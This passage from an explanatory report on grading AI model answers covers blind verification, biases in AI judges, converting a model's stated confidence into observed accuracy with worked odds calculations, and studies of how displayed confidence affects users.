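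When the same verifier also saw the source's choice, it ranked errors less well in all 12 combinations of source model and dataset. Its mean AUROC was 0.710, compared with 0.735 when it worked blind, and the difference was statistically clear in seven of the 12. Working blind also took fewer requests (5,206 instead of 6,544) because one set of ratings served all three source models. But this method requires a short list of possible answers. For an open question, the evaluator has to see the answer, so the office can hide only the confidence.

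Even when the stated confidence number is hidden from the grader, the answer's tone can still affect the grade. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare pairs of summaries with the same content. Rewriting one summary more assertively, without changing its facts, made the models choose it 4 to 11 percentage points more often. The shift was at most 2 points when the models had to write notes with supporting quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

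These judges also declared many more ties, which was usually the right verdict for such similar summaries. The study gives no confidence intervals and did not measure the cost of the extra prompts. Still, requiring the evaluator to write down its evidence before its grade seems a sensible precaution, and it gives the office a record to consult if a disagreement arises.

The office should hide the source's name as well. According to the research review in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), AI judges trust a text more when it is attributed to an expert than to an AI system, and they mark down expressions of uncertainty. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), seven AI judges scored three models' answers with and without the models' names. Naming the model made almost no difference on factual questions but a significant difference on politically sensitive ones.

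The judges in that study also proved that they had worked blind by recording a coded copy of each score on a public ledger before they learned who had written the answer. A time-stamped log that nobody can edit would work just as well for most offices.

None of these experiments showed a judge the source's stated confidence as a number, so the case for hiding that number from evaluators is an argument by analogy. But if an evaluator moved the grade toward the stated number, the two fields would agree too often, and the office would count the same evidence twice.

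### From "0.95" to a probability

Suppose an office has marked 1,000 answers that one version of a model gave to short factual questions. The model stated a confidence of 0.9 or above for 600 of them, and 432 of those were right. Of the other 400, 200 were right. When the model states 0.95 for a new answer, the office replaces that number with the accuracy observed for answers stated at 0.9 or above, which is 432/600 = 0.72.

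The office also has an independent check, which passes 85% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the new answer passes. The easiest way to combine the two is with odds, meaning the chance that the answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates:

$$\frac{0.72}{0.28} \times \frac{0.85}{0.30} \approx 2.57 \times 2.83 \approx 7.29$$

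Odds of 7.29 correspond to a probability of 7.29/8.29, or about 0.88. Counting gives the same result. The check would pass about 367 of the 432 right answers and 50 of the 168 wrong ones, so about 88% of the 417 answers that passed would be right.

Suppose instead the check shares many of the model's errors and passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is only 1.5, so the odds rise to 3.86 and the probability to about 0.79. This check passes slightly more right answers than the earlier check, but twice as many wrong ones.

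| Stated confidence | Before any check | Passes independent check | Fails independent check | Passes shared-error check | Fails shared-error check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or above | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Below 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

If the office had used the stated confidence of 0.95 without correcting it, a pass from the independent check would have raised the probability to 0.98. If it had ignored the stated confidence and started from the overall accuracy of 0.632, the result would have been 0.83. In this example, using the recalibrated confidence raises the final probability by about 5 percentage points compared with ignoring it, while using the uncorrected confidence would overstate the final probability by 10.

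The calculation assumes that the check's pass rates are the same whatever confidence the model stated. This can easily be wrong, because a false belief that makes the model confident may also lead the evaluator to pass the answer. If the independent check passed 45% of the wrong answers in the top band instead of 30%, a pass would raise the 0.72 only to 0.83. The office should therefore measure the pass rates separately for answers stated at 0.9 or above. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a similar approach to estimating a model's overall accuracy, including the judge's rates of passing right and wrong answers in the estimate and letting them differ between groups of answers. With a long enough log, the office can skip the formula and count how often past answers were right when the model stated 0.9 or above and the check passed them.

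The second decimal place is only approximate. With 600 answers in the band, the 0.72 is uncertain by about 4 points. The 30% pass rate, if measured on the band's 168 wrong answers, is uncertain by about 7 points, which alone puts the final figure between 0.86 and 0.90. Running the same check again doesn't justify multiplying by 2.83 a second time to get 0.95, because the second pass would mostly repeat the first.

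Mixing easy and hard questions can cause a larger error, because of the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues found. Suppose half of the 600 answers were to easy questions, with 270 of 300 right, and half to hard ones, with 162 of 300 right. The pooled figure of 0.72 is then much too low for an easy question (0.90) and much too high for a hard one (0.54). But splitting the record leaves fewer answers in each part, so the office should split it only where it expects a large difference.

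### When the two numbers disagree

The answer "Geoffrey Hinton" had a stated confidence of 0.95 and failed the independent check. According to the table, its chance of being right is 0.36, so the office should not use it without a further check. An answer with low stated confidence that passed the check would be about twice as likely to be right.

Someone should then look for evidence that neither the model nor the evaluator has used. If the model offered a basis for its answer, the quickest test is to look it up. Here it offered none, so a staff member finds Michio Sugeno on the official list of winners and logs that the evaluator was right. If no such list exists for a claim, the office can refer the question back to the model, as Pechan wanted analysts to do with collectors. The model's second answer needs a new entry, because overwriting the first would erase the number the office has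 to score. If nobody can settle the matter, the answer keeps its 0.36 and the log marks it unresolved.

In the example, about 182 of the 600 confident answers would fail the check, 118 of them wrong and 65 right. Resolving them at ten minutes each would take about 30 hours. An office with less time can start with the claims that would do the most harm if wrong.

As well as investigating the failures, the office should score a random sample of the answers that passed. About 50 wrong answers pass the check, and if the office assumes that every answer that passed was right, it will record 482 right answers out of 600, or 80%, instead of 72%. That would make both the model and the check look better than they are.

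The stated confidence and the assigned grade can both be useful even when they often disagree. In the stance test, Sabbaghan and Caragea compared their blind verifier with a measure based on the source model's own probabilities. Reviewing the riskiest 20% of answers caught 41% of the errors using the verifier's scores and 37% using the source's, but the two methods often caught different errors. Averaging the two rankings gave a mean AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.735 and 0.719 separately. This result was exploratory, and the average did worse than the verifier alone on one of the four datasets. An office can combine the two rankings to decide what to check first, as long as the log keeps both original numbers.

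### When a new version voids the record

The record applies to one model version, one prompt and one kind of question. If any of these changes, a stated 0.95 may mean something different. Meyer and colleagues limit their conclusions to the versions they tested, because a provider's update can change a model's accuracy and its calibration.

A new version therefore starts with an F on the Army's scale, however good the old one was. The old record can serve as a rough guide while the office marks new answers. About 100 answers are enough, judging by the Pinocchio results, to correct a badly wrong scale, but they are too few to detect a small change. Suppose 60 of the 100 have a stated confidence of 0.9 or above. If 54 of those are right (90%), the new version is almost certainly better in that band than the old one, which was right 72% of the time. If 47 are right (78%), the difference could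 easily be chance.

Testing the new version on the old questions takes less work, because the office already knows the answers. But some of those answers may have been in the new version's training data, so the office should include recent questions too. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, and repeating a fixed set of questions every month would reveal a large change.

The check's pass rates also need testing again, even if the check hasn't changed. The office measured the 30% on the old version's mistakes, and the new version may make mistakes that the check is more likely to share.

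### How displayed confidence affects users

The office also has to decide what to show the people who will use the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o with the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities, which the participants could not see.

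On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the answers were right. Only about half were right, because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. People used to better results from chatbots might well have expected more correct answers.

In the second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure" and varied in length. Participants gave lower estimates when the wording was less certain and higher estimates when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

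The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Their own answers were no more accurate, probably because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Wording that matches the model's confidence can therefore help users decide when to check an answer, but they still need a way to check it.

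Displaying an AI system's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes from short personal profiles. Participants did 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI system that displayed its confidence, and 40 alone again. The system was well calibrated on average, with mean confidence of 80.4% and accuracy of 80%. Participants were right only about 64% of the time, but their own confidence moved toward the system's and stayed closer to it after the system was gone. This made calibration worse for most of them, because they were already overconfident and the system's confidence was higher than theirs.

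Human evaluators who have spent the morning reading models' stated confidence may also grade differently in the afternoon, even if the office hides the numbers by then. Where possible, the people who grade blind should not be the ones who read the full entries. Telling participants after each case whether they had been right weakened the effect.

Another experiment suggests that an AI system's displayed certainty can affect people's confidence more than the quality of its advice does, though both effects were small. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the system was very certain than when it was not, and about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong.

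More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that users shown uncertainty word by word agreed with the AI system more but were no better at finding its errors. Users shown uncertainty for each relation that an answer asserted clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they relied on the display instead of checking for themselves. That reliance is a particular danger for a form meant to encourage checking.

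*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment with 500 people looking for health information. General warnings about risks reduced participants' trust in language models but did not make them more confident about deciding when to rely on one.

These results support showing users the observed frequency, such as "432 of 600 similar answers were right", next to the assigned grade and a link to whatever the evaluator checked. The raw 0.95 can stay in the log. None of the studies tested this display, and users might treat 72% as a reason not to check the answer, as they might with 95%.

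Users probably also need to see how past answers turned out, though even that may not be enough. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people relied heavily on a model's advice from the first trial. Without feedback, the advice still changed the minds of unsure people 89% of the time in the final trials, and of confident people 44% of the time. Reliance fell to about chance only among people who were very confident in their own answer and had learned from feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful.
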